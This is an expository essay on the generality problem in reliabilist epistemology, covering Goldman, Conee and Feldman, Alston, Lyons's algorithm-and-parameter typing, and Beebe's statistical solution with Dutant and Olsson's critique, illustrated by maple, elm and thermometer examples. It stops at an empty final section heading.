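# The generality problem and what validating one instance of a method establishes

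## Why a single use of a method has no reliability of its own

The generality problem is a problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Many philosophers hold that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process. But only a kind of process can be reliable, and each instance of forming a belief belongs to many kinds, some of which lead to the truth far more often than others. A philosopher who explains justification by reliability therefore has to say which kind counts. People who test instruments and procedures face a related problem, because they check a method on a few occasions and then want to rely on it on others.

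The standard example comes from the philosophers Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. Smith has good eyesight and knows the common trees. She looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple in plain view and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. Her belief is justified, and she knows that the maple is there. Light from the tree reaches her eyes, neural events follow, and these combine with standing conditions in her brain to bring about the belief. That sequence happens once, and it makes no sense to ask how often it gets things right. It is a process token: one particular event of forming a belief or using a method. A process type is a repeatable kind of process to which many tokens can belong. Smith's token belongs to all of these types, among others:

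- forming a belief by sight;
- going from a retinal image with certain exact features to the belief that a maple is nearby;
- classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves;
- classifying by species a tree that stands behind a solid obstruction.

The last entry applies because Smith was looking through a window, and glass is solid. Most solid obstructions are opaque, so people who try to name the species of trees behind them generally do badly, though Smith's token of this type succeeded. Sight in general is fairly reliable, and judging from a distinctively maple-like look that a maple is near is much more reliable. The list has no end, because every property of the event gives a further type.

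Process reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably yields true beliefs. "Process" must mean a type, and the relevant type is the one whose reliability decides, according to the theory, whether the belief from a given token is justified. Until someone explains what makes a type relevant, the theory has no consequences for Smith's belief. It is probably justified if the relevant type is sight, but it isn't if the type is seeing through solid obstructions. Conee and Feldman complain that philosophers often overlook this and judge a belief by whichever description of the process they happen to have used.

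*A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* (Olsson 2016) allows that a token can count as reliable in a derivative sense, through its type, but this requires someone to have already chosen the type. Speaking of mechanisms, such as the eye, helps little, even though they endure from one use to the next, because a mechanism can also be specified in several ways. When a person's judgement depends only on telling black from white, the mechanism might be the whole visual apparatus, the part sensitive to black and white, or only the portion of that part active at the time.

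### Goldman's theory of 1979

The modern form of the theory goes back to Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Goldman tried to explain when a belief is justified without using terms such as "evidence" or "good grounds", which already imply a judgment about justification. He allowed terms such as belief, truth, causation and statistical frequency. He argued that earlier proposals had failed because they ignored what causes a belief. Someone may reach a complicated mathematical truth by utterly confused reasoning, and the belief is unjustified even though it could not possibly be false. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization produce unjustified beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning produce justified ones, and the two groups differ in how often they lead to truth. Degrees of justification also match degrees of reliability. For example, a belief that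 one has seen a mountain goat is better justified after a good look at thirty yards than after a glimpse from far away. Goldman did not require perfect reliability, so a justified belief can be false. He set no exact threshold, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts it at presumably quite a lot more than half.

Good reasoning often leads to false conclusions when its premises are false. Goldman therefore distinguished processes that take beliefs among their inputs from processes that do not. He measured the reliability of a process without belief inputs, such as simple perception on his account, by the proportion of its output beliefs that are true. For inference and memory he used conditional reliability, the proportion of outputs that are true given that the inputs are true. A belief that comes from an inference is justified if the inference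 is conditionally reliable and the beliefs that went into it are themselves justified. Suppose Smith goes on to infer from her maple belief that the gutters will fill with leaves in autumn. Whether her conclusion is justified depends on how reliable that kind of inference is and on whether the maple belief, which came from seeing, is justified. To assess the conclusion, a reliabilist has to find a relevant type for the inference and another for the seeing.

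Goldman himself noted that one can describe the step from inputs to outputs very broadly or very narrowly, and that the choice partly determines the degree of reliability. He said that ordinary thought slices processes broadly, but he could not say exactly how. If the Pope is infallible, the process of believing whatever he asserts never errs, yet Goldman did not think it would justify the resulting beliefs. He tentatively proposed to exclude it by admitting only process types that can take inputs with any content. This restriction removes some awkward candidates, but it does not help decide whether the relevant type is sight or sight in good light.

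### Types that are too narrow and types that are too broad

In *Reliability and Justification*, Richard Feldman (1985) named the two ways of getting the choice wrong. William Alston (1995) quotes his account of them at length in *How to Think about Reliability*.

If the relevant type is narrow enough, it has only one member. In *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, Samuel Kampa gives the example of inferring, at noon on January 1, that one is writing this very essay. That inference occurs once and its conclusion is true, so the type is 100% reliable. If the conclusion had been false, the type would have been 0% reliable. Feldman called this the single case problem. If every relevant type were like that, all true beliefs would be justified and all false ones unjustified. A lucky guess would then be as justified as a careful measurement, and a careful measurement spoiled by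 a freak accident would be as unjustified as a wrong guess.

Broad types fail differently. If the relevant type for every inference is simply "inferring", then valid deductions belong to the same type as hasty generalizations and the fallacy of concluding that it rained from the premises that rain would wet the grass and that the grass is wet. Since a type has only one degree of reliability, all of these conclusions are equally justified, which is absurd. This no-distinction problem also affects types that seem much less crude than "inferring". Conee and Feldman discuss brief and hasty scanning, one of Goldman's own examples of a poor process. A single glance can fully justify the belief that there is a tree in the backyard, but not a belief about exactly how many leaves the tree has.

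### Reliability as a disposition

Alston thought that the single case problem rested on a misunderstanding of the word "reliable". Reliability is a disposition, like elasticity. A rubber band is elastic even if nobody ever stretches it, because it would spring back if somebody did. A thermometer may likewise be reliable before anyone has taken a reading with it. A process type is reliable if it would yield a high proportion of truths over a suitable run of cases, whether or not those cases ever occur. Goldman had left it open whether he meant this kind of tendency or actual frequencies. Alston could not see how anyone would seriously mean actual frequencies.

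An example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* supports Alston here. Surgeons give perfect vision to a man who has been blind from birth. He wakes, sees a very lifelike stuffed cat, hears a meow nearby and believes that the cat is real. He is terrified of cats and dies of a heart attack. The only belief his new eyesight ever gave him was false, but it would be odd to conclude that his eyesight was unreliable. A track record is evidence about reliability, and Alston regarded counting successes as the most direct way of finding out about it, but reliability does not consist in the record.

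So a type with one actual member need not be either perfectly reliable or completely unreliable. Narrow types still cause trouble, though. Conee and Feldman consider types so specific that all their members end in the same belief. If that belief is a necessary truth, such as a theorem of arithmetic, every possible member of the type yields a truth, and someone who merely guesses the theorem has used a perfectly reliable process. Ordinary beliefs raise a similar problem. Jones looks carefully at a tree and believes that it is a beech, prompted by features that in fact only beeches have. He may know nothing about beeches, and the features may prompt him for a bad reason or for none. The very specific type that leads from those features to that belief would still yield truths in all the situations people normally meet, so his lucky guess comes out as well justified as an expert's judgement.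 A type can have this kind of defect however many members it has. Feldman's original list of types includes "processes that lead to true beliefs", which has countless members and cannot produce a falsehood in any actual or possible case.

Counting possible inferences as well as actual ones does not solve the no-distinction problem, because "inferring" is just as crude a category either way. Alston claimed only that this move removes the single case problem. He separately proposed that the psychological function at work in forming a belief determines the choice of type, and he limited the suitable run of cases to situations of the sort people typically encounter.

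### What a solution would have to do

Conee and Feldman set three conditions on any answer. One is that it must be principled, which rules out choosing a new type for each example to get the right verdict. They compare a reliabilist who does this to someone who says that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, but decides what made each horse suitable only after seeing which one won, and so hasn't explained what makes horses win. A principled rule may still be vague, and it may give no answer where there is no definite fact about whether a belief is justified.

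The answer must also classify beliefs defensibly. A rule that assigns exactly one type to every token is easy to write, but most such rules would produce a preposterous theory, because the reliability of the types they select would be unrelated to how well justified the beliefs are.

Finally, the answer must stay true to reliabilism. Suppose a philosopher recognizes just two relevant types, belief based on adequate evidence and belief based on inadequate evidence. The results might be excellent, but the quality of the evidence would explain them, and the talk of processes would add nothing. This condition makes the demand for defensible verdicts harder to meet, because the easiest way to get the verdicts right is to build a judgement about justification into the description of the type, which a reliabilist may not do.

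Solving the generality problem does not require a practical procedure for finding the relevant type in a given case. Olsson points out that Feldman explicitly said in 1985 that he was not asking for one. Olsson adds that rival theories of knowledge don't usually provide one either.

### Typing, range and transfer

A kitchen thermometer shows how this philosophical problem relates to the one testers face. Suppose a cook buys one unit of a certain model and tests it at home, at sea level. It reads 0 degrees Celsius in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, as it should. The next day it reads 74 in a roast chicken, and she believes the chicken is at 74 degrees.

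Her reading of the chicken belongs to many types: readings by this unit, readings by this model, readings by probe thermometers, readings taken in meat. The typing question is which of these is the relevant type, the one whose reliability decides whether her belief about the chicken is justified. The range question is which situations to measure that type's reliability in. Alston remarks that it is no objection to his thermometer that it would misread the temperature of the sun, but errors in a freezer or a very hot oven are harder to dismiss. The transfer question is which types gained support when the thermometer passed its two checks. The support may extend only to this unit's readings close to 0 and 100, or also to its readings in between, or to the readings of every unit of the model.

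Answering the typing question does not settle the transfer question. Suppose a philosopher proves that the relevant type is readings by this model, and that home kitchens are the right range. The cook still has two correct readings from one unit. She can infer little from them about the rest of the model if the factory adjusts each thermometer by hand, but more if all the units share one well-controlled design. She therefore needs to know something about how the thermometers are made, which she cannot learn from a theory of justification.

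The typing question and the transfer question also concern different sorts of fact. On Goldman's theory, a belief can be justified even if the believer has no idea that it is. If the relevant type is reliable and nothing else is amiss, the cook's belief about the chicken is justified on his view even if she never checked the thermometer's accuracy. The transfer question is about what her checks are evidence for, so it would not arise without them.

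The classical debate is about typing. Conee and Feldman treat the range of situations as a separate task and adopt Alston's formula for it, since they think the generality problem arises whatever one says there. Anyone who validates a method by checking its outputs against answers known in another way also has to ask whether the result transfers to other cases. The cook tests her thermometer in melting ice, whose temperature she already knows, but she bought it to measure the temperature of chicken. Alston mentions transfer once, in passing. He writes that after finding by counting that certain perceptual processes are reliable, we have some basis for inferring that "sufficiently similar" processes are likely to be reliable too. He doesn't say how similar they have to be, or in which respects.

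## Sorting belief-forming processes by psychological mechanism

Alston said little about transfer, but he denied that anyone has to choose the relevant type of belief-forming process. When Smith recognizes the maple, her mind forms a belief from certain features of what she sees. Alston thought it a matter of psychological fact which features it uses and how they determine the belief, and he held that this fact fixes the type.

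### One operative function for each belief

Alston took from Goldman the idea that a process maps inputs to outputs, as the mathematical function of addition maps 2 and 3 to 5. A habit or mechanism in the mind can embody such a function. Alston limited the process to its last step, from conscious experience and any contributing background beliefs to the new belief, so it excludes light rays and optic nerves. Smith's inputs are features of how the tree looks to her. If she responds to the shape of the leaves and ignores the bark, she would have formed the same belief had the bark looked smoother. The relevant type contains all actual and possible belief formations that follow the same function. "Processes that occur on Wednesday" is not a relevant type, because the day of the week did nothing to produce the belief.

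Inference works the same way. Someone believes that John will come to the party if he is well, and that he is well, and concludes that he will come. This looks like modus ponens, the valid rule that leads from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", but the person may be disposed to draw that conclusion from any beliefs about John. According to Alston, exactly one such principle is at work, and its reliability is the one that matters. A psychologist could try to identify the principle by giving the person other premises, some with that form and some without, and looking for a pattern in the conclusions. Such tests never rule out every alternative, but Alston saw no reason to deny a fact merely because it is hard to discover. He called the assumption that there is such a fact psychological realism, and conceded that reliabilism fails without it.

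Conee and Feldman accept that there is a fact about whether Smith responded to leaves or to bark, but they reply that several functions still include her actual input and output. One maps the exact leaf shape she saw to the belief that a maple is nearby. Another maps a range of similar shapes to that belief. A broader one maps leaf shapes in general to beliefs about maples, oaks and elms. Smith has all the dispositions these functions describe, and her one act of recognition manifests them all.

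They compare her to a pot of water that comes to the boil at sea level. The event is an instance of boiling water at sea-level pressure, of boiling water, and of boiling a liquid. Water at that pressure has a single boiling point, but the boiling point of water in general depends on the pressure, and that of liquids in general also depends on the liquid. All three descriptions are physically accurate, and nothing in the pot makes one of them the real one.

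Alston had anticipated part of this. He pointed out that the output is fixed, since Smith came to believe that there was a maple in front of her and not merely a plant. But the broader functions in Conee and Feldman's reply also yield the maple belief when given Smith's input, so fixing the output does not exclude them. Alston himself thought that a single broad function probably covers all judgements of colour, because they vary so systematically with the visual input. He found no such system in most other perceptual beliefs and took their functions to be as specific as possible. For instance, he thought a person probably has many separate functions for recognizing dogs, corresponding to the different ways dogs look.

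### The narrowest causal type

In 1986 Goldman conjectured, without fully trusting the idea, that when several types are causally operative in producing a belief, the relevant type is the narrowest of them. Conee and Feldman elaborate that two tokens share a relevant type only if they have the same causally active features at every stage from the experience to the belief. This gives each token one relevant type and excludes features that play no causal role, such as the day of the week.

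But if psychological causes determine what a person believes, all the processes of such a type end in the same belief, so guessing a theorem again counts as perfectly reliable. Likewise, a process that leads to a false sum is perfectly unreliable, however carefully the person worked. The belief that someone believes something makes itself true, so every process leading to it is perfectly reliable too. In all these cases, reliability depends only on the content of the belief, not on how the person reached it.

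The lucky guess about the beech raised the same problem for ordinary beliefs, and Conee and Feldman's elm case adds a plainly foolish method. Smith and Jones both look at a leaf with a particular number of tiny notches around its edge, a feature that only elm leaves have. Smith knows what elms look like. Jones has made up the idea that the magic number for elms is nine. He counts the notches, divides by six (his "tree number"), gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. The two processes have different steps, so they belong to different narrowest types. But both types start from an input that people normally get only from elms, and both end in the belief that the tree is an elm. Both are therefore thoroughly reliable. On this way of sorting processes, Jones is as well justified as Smith.

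Process reliabilism should be able to distinguish Smith's method from Jones's, since Smith's generally works and Jones's does not. Conee and Feldman conclude that the theory needs much broader types. Jones's type would have to include his uses of numerology on other trees.

Conee and Feldman also consider letting the best psychological explanation of a belief determine which process type is relevant. Ralph Baergen had appealed to David Marr's theory of vision, on which people classify what they see by comparing it with a mental catalogue that runs from rough categories to fine ones. Baergen suggested that the beliefs that something is an animal and that it is a mountain goat therefore come from different processes, and that the process for the rough category is likely to be more reliable. Conee and Feldman answer that someone may know at a glance that she is looking at a whale and be less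 well justified in believing that it is a mammal. They also doubt that a belief has a single best explanation, because a narrow explanation suits some purposes and a broad one suits others.

### Lyons's algorithms and parameters

Lyons (2019), in *Algorithm and Parameters*, works out a psychological answer in much more detail. He asks only which process produced a belief, not which environments to measure its reliability in. In the abstract of a talk, *Cognitive Processes for Epistemologists*, he claims that sorting processes goes a substantial way towards solving the generality problem, but not all the way.

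Psychologists already argue about whether two performances involve the same process. Many think that people judge the number of objects in a group of up to three or four by one process and larger numbers by another, and that recognizing faces differs from recognizing other things. But nobody thinks that recognizing ukuleles involves a different process from recognizing candles. Lyons takes these debates to be about algorithms, meaning step-by-step procedures for computing a function. Multiplication is one function, and there are at least three algorithms for it. To multiply 23 by 14, a person or a machine can:

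- look up the answer, 322, in a very large table of products;
- start from zero and add 23 fourteen times;
- use the school method, which gives 92 for the 4 and 230 for the 1 in the tens place, and add these partial products.

Each step is itself a function, such as multiplying two digits, and may have its own algorithm. A complete description continues down to steps that the brain or machine carries out directly. Two tokens belong to the same psychological process type if they have the same complete description.

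These types are still too coarse for epistemology. A person may use the same algorithm in daylight and at dusk, or sober and drunk, and yet be less justified at dusk or when drunk. Lyons therefore adds parameters, which are general psychological variables that systematically affect processing across a wide range of inputs. His examples include attention, mood, the number of distracting objects, the contrast of the image on the retina and how closely a stimulus matches a stored template. Two tokens share a relevant type if and only if they have the same complete algorithmic description and the same parameter values. If several processes contribute to a belief, the relevant type includes the algorithm and parameter values of each.

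The same algorithm can be more reliable at some parameter values than at others. One reason is that the inputs change. Dim light, for example, produces a different range of images, which the algorithm may handle badly. Drink or distraction can also add noise, so that the same input leads to different beliefs on different occasions. A parameter can also cause a switch of algorithm, as when someone with too much to think about falls back on a quick rule of thumb.

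Lyons must limit how finely processes can be divided, or every belief would again get its own type. A function is a set of input-output pairs, so one could split it into smaller sets and count recognizing dogs and recognizing cats as separate algorithms. He prevents this by appealing to the underlying mechanism. A function is unitary if a mechanism can compute it and no part of that mechanism could compute any part of the function without help from other mechanisms. If no brain injury could remove the ability to recognize dogs without also removing the ability to recognize cats, the two share an algorithm. The same test explains why recognizing ukuleles and recognizing candles do not need separate processes.

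A variable is a parameter for a given algorithm only if some psychological law describes how it affects that algorithm's operation. For example, the number of digits affects how long the school method of multiplication takes, but not how long it takes to look up a product. There are presumably laws about contrast and attention, but none about seeing cows or about Tuesdays, so these can't be parameters.

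This partly answers Conee and Feldman's complaint that many functions operate together. Lyons can agree that they do, because he has a rule for choosing among them. The rule excludes the function from one exact leaf shape to one belief, because that is only part of what a unitary mechanism does. It also excludes "vision" as too broad, because the term names no algorithm.

### The maple tree worked through

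Lyons applies his scheme to Smith and her maple. The algorithm is some form of visual object recognition for natural things. If she also relied on recognizing an outdoor scene, or on the movement of the branches, the complete description includes that too. The parameters include the contrast of the image, the size of the tree on her retina, her eyesight and the sharpness of the templates she matches trees against. If her visual system combines several independent cues, the weight of each cue is also a parameter.

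Sorting by psychological mechanism rules out all of Conee and Feldman's candidate types. "Forming a belief by sight" is far too broad. The types that mention maples or leaf shapes include particular contents but specify no algorithm. The type that involves classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction treats the window as a psychological variable, but clear glass changes nothing in Smith's mind. Frosted glass would, because it would blur the image and lower the contrast.

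The relevant reliability is the proportion of truths that this algorithm would yield at these parameter values, whether Smith is looking at a maple, an oak or a cat. Suppose she looks again at dusk. On the version of the theory that Lyons develops in most detail, parameters are internal to the person, so the dim light counts only through its effects on the information that reaches her, such as lower contrast. Her token process now belongs to a different type, and if that type is less reliable, her belief is less well justified, though still true. Nobody can yet describe either type in full, but Lyons points out that comparing them requires only knowing that some factor is a parameter and lowers reliability.

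Some parameters, such as contrast, vary continuously, so two tokens may never have exactly the same values and each type may have only one actual member. Lyons replies that reliabilists could use ranges of values, provided they fix the ranges in advance. He also agrees with Alston that reliability need not be a track record, and remarks that a coin flipped once and then destroyed need not be biased.

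A harder objection concerns a birdwatcher who uses one algorithm for all birds and, without knowing it, is much better with some species than with others. Species is not a parameter of the algorithm, and neither is reliability, which results from processing and doesn't affect it. So in at least some such cases, Lyons has to call all her beliefs about birds equally justified. Michael Bishop and Klemens Kappel objected to this in conversation. Lyons replies with the example of someone who "multiplies" numbers by adding them. This person's belief that 2 × 2 is 4 is correct but clearly unjustified, because the method is bad even though it works here. Lyons adds that real differences between species often involve a difference in parameters, as when someone uses seven features to identify blue jays and only two to identify crows.

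The multiplication example is persuasive because the method as a whole is terrible. It gives less support to the reverse verdict, which Lyons also accepts, that if the birdwatcher's algorithm is mostly good, she is highly justified even about a species she consistently gets wrong.

Lyons accepts a similar result for logic. Suppose people judge an argument valid if they cannot think of a counterexample within a few tenths of a second. This procedure ignores logical form, so it will occasionally accept an invalid argument, such as the inference from wet grass to rain. The conclusion is then exactly as justified as one that follows by modus ponens, provided the procedure and its parameter values are the same. Alston had treated modus ponens and its invalid counterpart as separate functions, each with its own reliability. For Lyons, "deduction" and "hasty generalization" describe the problem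 someone is solving or the form of the argument, not the process used, and different people may solve the same problem by different algorithms.

### Hallucination and wishful seeing

Most epistemologists think that someone who hallucinates a dagger, and has no reason to suspect it, is justified in believing that a dagger is in front of her. On Lyons's scheme, only some such beliefs are justified, at least if processes and parameters are both internal to the person. Suppose a neuroscientist stimulates her sense organs exactly as a real dagger would. Everything inside her proceeds as in normal perception, so the process type is the same and her belief is justified. Macbeth's dagger, on Lyons's reading, came from his thoughts and emotions by a very different algorithm that is surely much less reliable, so his belief is unjustified even if the two daggers look the same.

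This consequence appalled Lyons at first, and he considered abandoning the project. He later defended the consequence by comparing hallucination with cases in which a person's state of mind affects what she sees. A novice prospector wants to find gold so badly that a yellow rock looks like gold to him. Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry, and this makes his neutral face look angry to her. Many philosophers, including some who reject reliabilism, think that the resulting beliefs are unjustified. If they are right, an experience's origin can prevent it from justifying a belief, and Lyons sees no reason to exempt Macbeth's hallucination. He notes that some people think the prospector is justified, and the comparison gives them no reason to accept his view.

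Chris Tucker used wishful seeing to argue against reliabilism. A perceptual process could be very unreliable when desires influence it, yet reliable overall because they rarely do. Tucker argued that a reliabilist would then have to call wishful seeing justified. Lyons replies that desire is a parameter of the process because it systematically affects processing, so seeing under the influence of a strong desire belongs to a different type from seeing without it. Only the reliability of the desire-influenced type then matters to whether the wishful seer's belief is justified.

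On this account, influence from beliefs or emotions is not always harmful. It may lower the threshold at which a detector responds, so that a person spots more of what is there but also makes more false identifications. Or it may lead her to examine certain things more thoroughly, so that she misses fewer of them without making more false identifications. If an irrational fear of snakes makes someone better at spotting snakes in the second way, her beliefs about snakes are justified. The fear's irrationality does not matter, because whether an attitude is rational is not a parameter. By the same reasoning, a reasonable expectation can leave a perceptual belief unjustified if it makes the perceiver less accurate. Lyons describes the mechanisms as speculative, so judging any real prospector would require evidence about how desire affects vision.

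### The elm case and necessary truths

Lyons's scheme seems to give the right verdict on the elm numerologist, a case he does not discuss: Smith is justified and Jones is not. Smith matches what she sees against stored templates. Jones counts, divides and compares the result with a magic number, which is a different algorithm. He could run it on oaks and beeches too, with whatever numbers he has invented for them, and most of the resulting beliefs would be false. The description of the type does not mention elms, so nobody can narrow the type to the one kind of tree for which the method happens to work.

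This verdict is less secure if Jones has no numbers for other trees and is simply convinced that nine means elm. He then applies a rule he believes to a count he has made, and a botanist who uses a sound identification key does much the same. Lyons allows that a single algorithm for slow, deliberate reasoning may work on many premises. If so, Jones and the botanist may be using the same type of inference, and the flaw in Jones's belief is the premise he made up. His conclusion is still unjustified, because Goldman requires the beliefs going into an inference to be justified, but in this version of the case the typing of the inference contributes nothing to that result.

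Some reliabilists want to give the believer's evidence a larger role in the theory. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, finds it promising to combine reliabilism with elements of evidentialism, the view that justification depends on a person's evidence.

Necessary truths cause less trouble for Lyons's types than for the narrowest causal type, because his types usually cover more than one belief. Someone who guesses a theorem has used a process that also yields guesses about other questions, many of them false. The person who adds instead of multiplying gets the right product for 2 and 2 and for 0 and 0, but for no other pair of whole numbers, so the method does not justify believing the necessary truth that 2 × 2 is 4.

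Memorized answers are harder to sort. Suppose a child guesses that 7 × 8 is 56 and recalls it from then on. If the brain stores each product separately, an injury could remove this one and leave the rest. By Lyons's test, recalling this product would then seem to have its own algorithm, with only one possible output, and would be perfectly reliable. Lyons could reply that the child uses a general process of recall, which also retrieves wrong answers, and that the stored product is only an item it retrieves. But then a product she guessed and one she learned from a teacher may come from the same type of recall. To tell them apart, a reliabilist would have to count the original guess as part of the process, and Lyons expressly sets aside the question of how far back a process extends.

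### What a test of a process bears on

If Lyons is right, testers often describe their results too broadly. When a woman passes an eye test in a bright room, her result is evidence that the algorithm she used is reliable at the contrast, image size and level of attention during the test. It does not show that her vision is reliable, because "vision" does not name a process whose reliability anyone could measure. The result also supports her reading of road signs in daylight if she uses the same algorithm there with the same parameter values. To extend it to dusk, she would also have to know how lower contrast affects that algorithm.

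She would also need to know which algorithm it was, and correct answers may not reveal this. Someone who adds instead of multiplying will pass a multiplication test that contains only 2 × 2 and 0 × 0, but will get 2 × 3 wrong. Lyons mentions a more realistic example. Psychologists widely agree that people can read a word aloud in two ways, by looking it up in a mental store of known words or by converting letters into sounds by rule. A child who reads a list of familiar words correctly may have relied on the store throughout. Her score would then be no evidence of how well she applies the rules. To test that, a teacher would have to give her invented words.

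On the other hand, a result can extend across contents that look very different. If people recognize ukuleles and candles by the same process, a test with ukuleles is also evidence about the process they use for candles. But that evidence concerns the reliability of the process as a whole, and someone who relies on it may need to know how reliable it is for one kind of content. On Lyons's view, the birdwatcher's beliefs about two species may be equally justified, although she is nearly always right about one and often wrong about the other. A single score from a test that mixed the two species would mislead anyone who depended on her to identify the one she often gets wrong.

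## Sorting processes by statistics or by ordinary classification

The birdwatcher's mixed score is an instance of the reference class problem. To base the probability of one event on a frequency, we have to choose a group of cases to count, called the reference class, and every event belongs to indefinitely many such groups. Suppose the birdwatcher has just identified a bird in the rain as a crow. She may be right about crows 98% of the time, about birds in general 80% of the time, and about birds in the rain 70% of the time. If probabilities are frequencies, the chance that she is right this time has no value until someone picks a class. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, note that this problem strongly resembles the generality problem, and they examine an attempt to solve both in the same way.

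For forecasting, the obvious advice is to use the narrowest class with adequate statistics. A narrower class takes more of the circumstances into account but contains fewer cases. If the birdwatcher has named only one crow in the rain, her success rate in that class is either 0% or 100%, which is useless as a forecast. A forecaster can accept this limit and gather more data, but a reliabilist can't make adequate statistics a condition in a theory of justification, because whether a belief is justified does not depend on how many similar cases somebody has recorded.

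In 1971 the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed using the broadest class that no relevant factor divides further. James Beebe adapted this idea to belief-forming processes in 2004, and Goldman later listed Beebe's proposal as one of four that deserved special attention.

### Beebe's two steps

Beebe started from David Marr's view that a full explanation of an information-processing system has three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry the procedure out. According to Beebe, a type can be relevant to a token only if all its members:

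- solve the same type of information-processing problem as the token;
- use the same algorithm to solve it;
- have the same cognitive architecture, meaning the same complete set of fundamental cognitive capacities.

He did not require the same physical parts, since physically different systems can carry out the same process. "Forming a belief by sight" fails the test because people use many procedures when they see.

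This step still admits types narrowed by irrelevant details. If all the members of a type meet the three requirements, so do the members that occur in middle-aged men on Wednesdays. Beebe's second step uses statistics to exclude such types. A factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B within a class A if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A), that is, if the outcome is more or less likely among members of A that have C than among all members of A. Here the outcome is a true belief. A type is homogeneous if no factor that divides it is statistically relevant to truth. Beebe meant that no such factor exists, which is a stronger condition than that none is known. The relevant type is the broadest homogeneous type that contains the token and passed the first step.

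Suppose Smith identifies 100 trees by one procedure and gets 81 right. The table shows her results for several ways of dividing the trees, using frequencies in place of probabilities.

| Class of identifications | Right | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81 of 100 | 81% |
| In daylight | 57 of 60 | 95% |
| At dusk | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| In daylight on a Wednesday | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| The tree is what she believes it is | 81 of 81 | 100% |
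| The tree is not what she believes it is | 0 of 19 | 0% |

The whole set is not homogeneous, because light changes the rate. The day of the week does not change it, and if no other factor besides light did, the relevant type for a daylight identification would be the class of 60. The class of 20 on Wednesdays would also be homogeneous, but it is not the broadest. Smith's belief about the maple on a sunny afternoon would therefore be better justified than a similar belief at dusk, and we could reach that result without consulting intuitions about justification. Beebe's rule is more permissive than Lyons's algorithm and parameters, because a factor only needs to change the truth rate and need not be psychological.

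### The collapse of reliability into truth

The last two rows of the table undermine this result. Whether the tree is what Smith believes it to be is also a factor, and no factor could change the truth rate more, because it divides the daylight class into 57 true beliefs and 3 false ones. The daylight class is therefore not homogeneous.

Dutant and Olsson turn this into a general proof. Suppose Beebe's rule selects type T for a token that produces a true belief. Let T+ contain the members of T that produce true beliefs, so that its reliability is 1. If T were less reliable than T+, belonging to T+ would be statistically relevant, and T would not be homogeneous. But the rule selects only homogeneous types, so the reliability of T must also be 1. By the same reasoning, any type the rule selects for a false belief has a reliability of 0. Beebe's first step cannot exclude T+, because the members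 of T+ solve the same problem as the other members of T, with the same algorithm and architecture.

Goldman had already wondered whether a suitable class always exists. If none does, the theory has no consequences for the belief in question. If one does, reliability is the same thing as truth, and the theory gives the same verdicts as in the single case problem, although the type now has many members. In Smith's case, the relevant type for a true belief is now a version of the "processes that lead to true beliefs" on Feldman's original list.

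One way to try to stop the collapse is to ignore small differences in reliability. Doing so would also keep age and sex out of Beebe's type if middle-aged men identified trees only slightly better than other people. Dutant and Olsson first consider counting a factor only if it moves reliability across the threshold between reliable and unreliable processes. Suppose the threshold is 90%. The daylight class is above it, at 95%, but its 3 false beliefs form a part that is 0% reliable, so the class still divides. The dusk class is below the threshold, at 60%, but its 24 true beliefs form a part that is 100% reliable, so it divides too.

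They also consider counting a factor only if it changes the rate by some minimum amount, such as 10 percentage points. Separating out the true daylight beliefs raises the rate by only 5 points, but separating out the false ones lowers it by 95. Any minimum below 50 points has the same defect, because the rate of a mixed class is always at least 50 points from at least one of 0% and 100%.

### Better rules for dividing a class

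Salmon's theory avoids the collapse through a condition that Beebe left out. A factor may divide a class only if one can determine which cases have it without referring to the outcome. If the outcome of interest is drawing a red ball from an urn, one may divide the draws by which hand made them or by whether the previous ball was red, but not by whether the ball drawn is red. For the same reason, the condition rules out dividing Smith's beliefs into true and false ones.

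But this condition still admits factors that have nothing to do with justification. Suppose Smith is bad at identifying trees and calls anything with biggish leaves a maple. She looks at 100 such trees, of which 30 are maples, so she is right 30% of the time. Thirty of the 100 trees stand on streets lined with maples, and she is right about 27 of those. Being near other maples raises her success rate to 90%, and one can find out whether other maples are nearby without asking whether her belief is true. On this rule, her belief may count as justified if she is on a street lined with maples.

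A defender of the theory might reply that the presence of maples is too closely tied to the outcome. Dutant and Olsson offer substitutes, such as the presence of maples a few seconds earlier or of DNA fragments found only in maples. The defender also cannot exclude every factor that improves Smith's chances, because good light improves them too, and Beebe wanted to include it.

Dutant and Olsson trace the trouble to the purpose of Salmon's method, which is to estimate the probability of a single event. For that purpose, it rightly takes into account everything that affects the chance of the outcome and is fixed independently of it. A pedestrian who wants to know whether to believe Smith on this particular street should use the 90% figure. But a belief can be very likely to be true because circumstances are exceptionally favourable, even if a bad method produced it. A reliabilist therefore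 cannot determine whether Smith's belief is justified from the probability that she is right this time.

Another repair allows only divisions into natural kinds, the kinds that appear in scientific laws. "True belief" does not seem to be one of them, and "near a maple" probably isn't either. But psychology, neurology and chemistry classify the same events differently, and if reliabilists combine the categories of these sciences, the resulting classes may not appear in the laws of any science. Using physics alone would not help either, since it is hard to see how a purely physical description of a process could bear on whether processes of that kind lead to truth.

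Dutant and Olsson also show that Beebe's rule may select more than one type. Suppose Smith has judged four trees and was wrong only about one that was both far away and in poor light. Her belief about another tree, which was close and well lit, belongs to both the class of close views and the class of well-lit views. Both classes have perfect records and neither contains the other, so there is no single broadest class, unless one may also form the class of views that are close or well lit.

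This seems less damaging than the collapse. If two homogeneous classes share a member, and one may divide each by membership in the other, the rate in their overlap must equal the rate in each, so Smith's belief gets the same verdict whichever class a reliabilist chooses. Dutant and Olsson themselves allow that, strictly speaking, a solution may pick several types for a token if all are reliable or all are unreliable.

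They find a more serious gap in Beebe's first step, which assumes that each token solves one definite problem by one algorithm. The problem Smith solves may be identifying the species of a tree she sees, identifying the species of that particular tree, or finding out whether there are maples nearby. Choosing among these descriptions is already part of the generality problem.

### Kampa's repair and Tolly's reply

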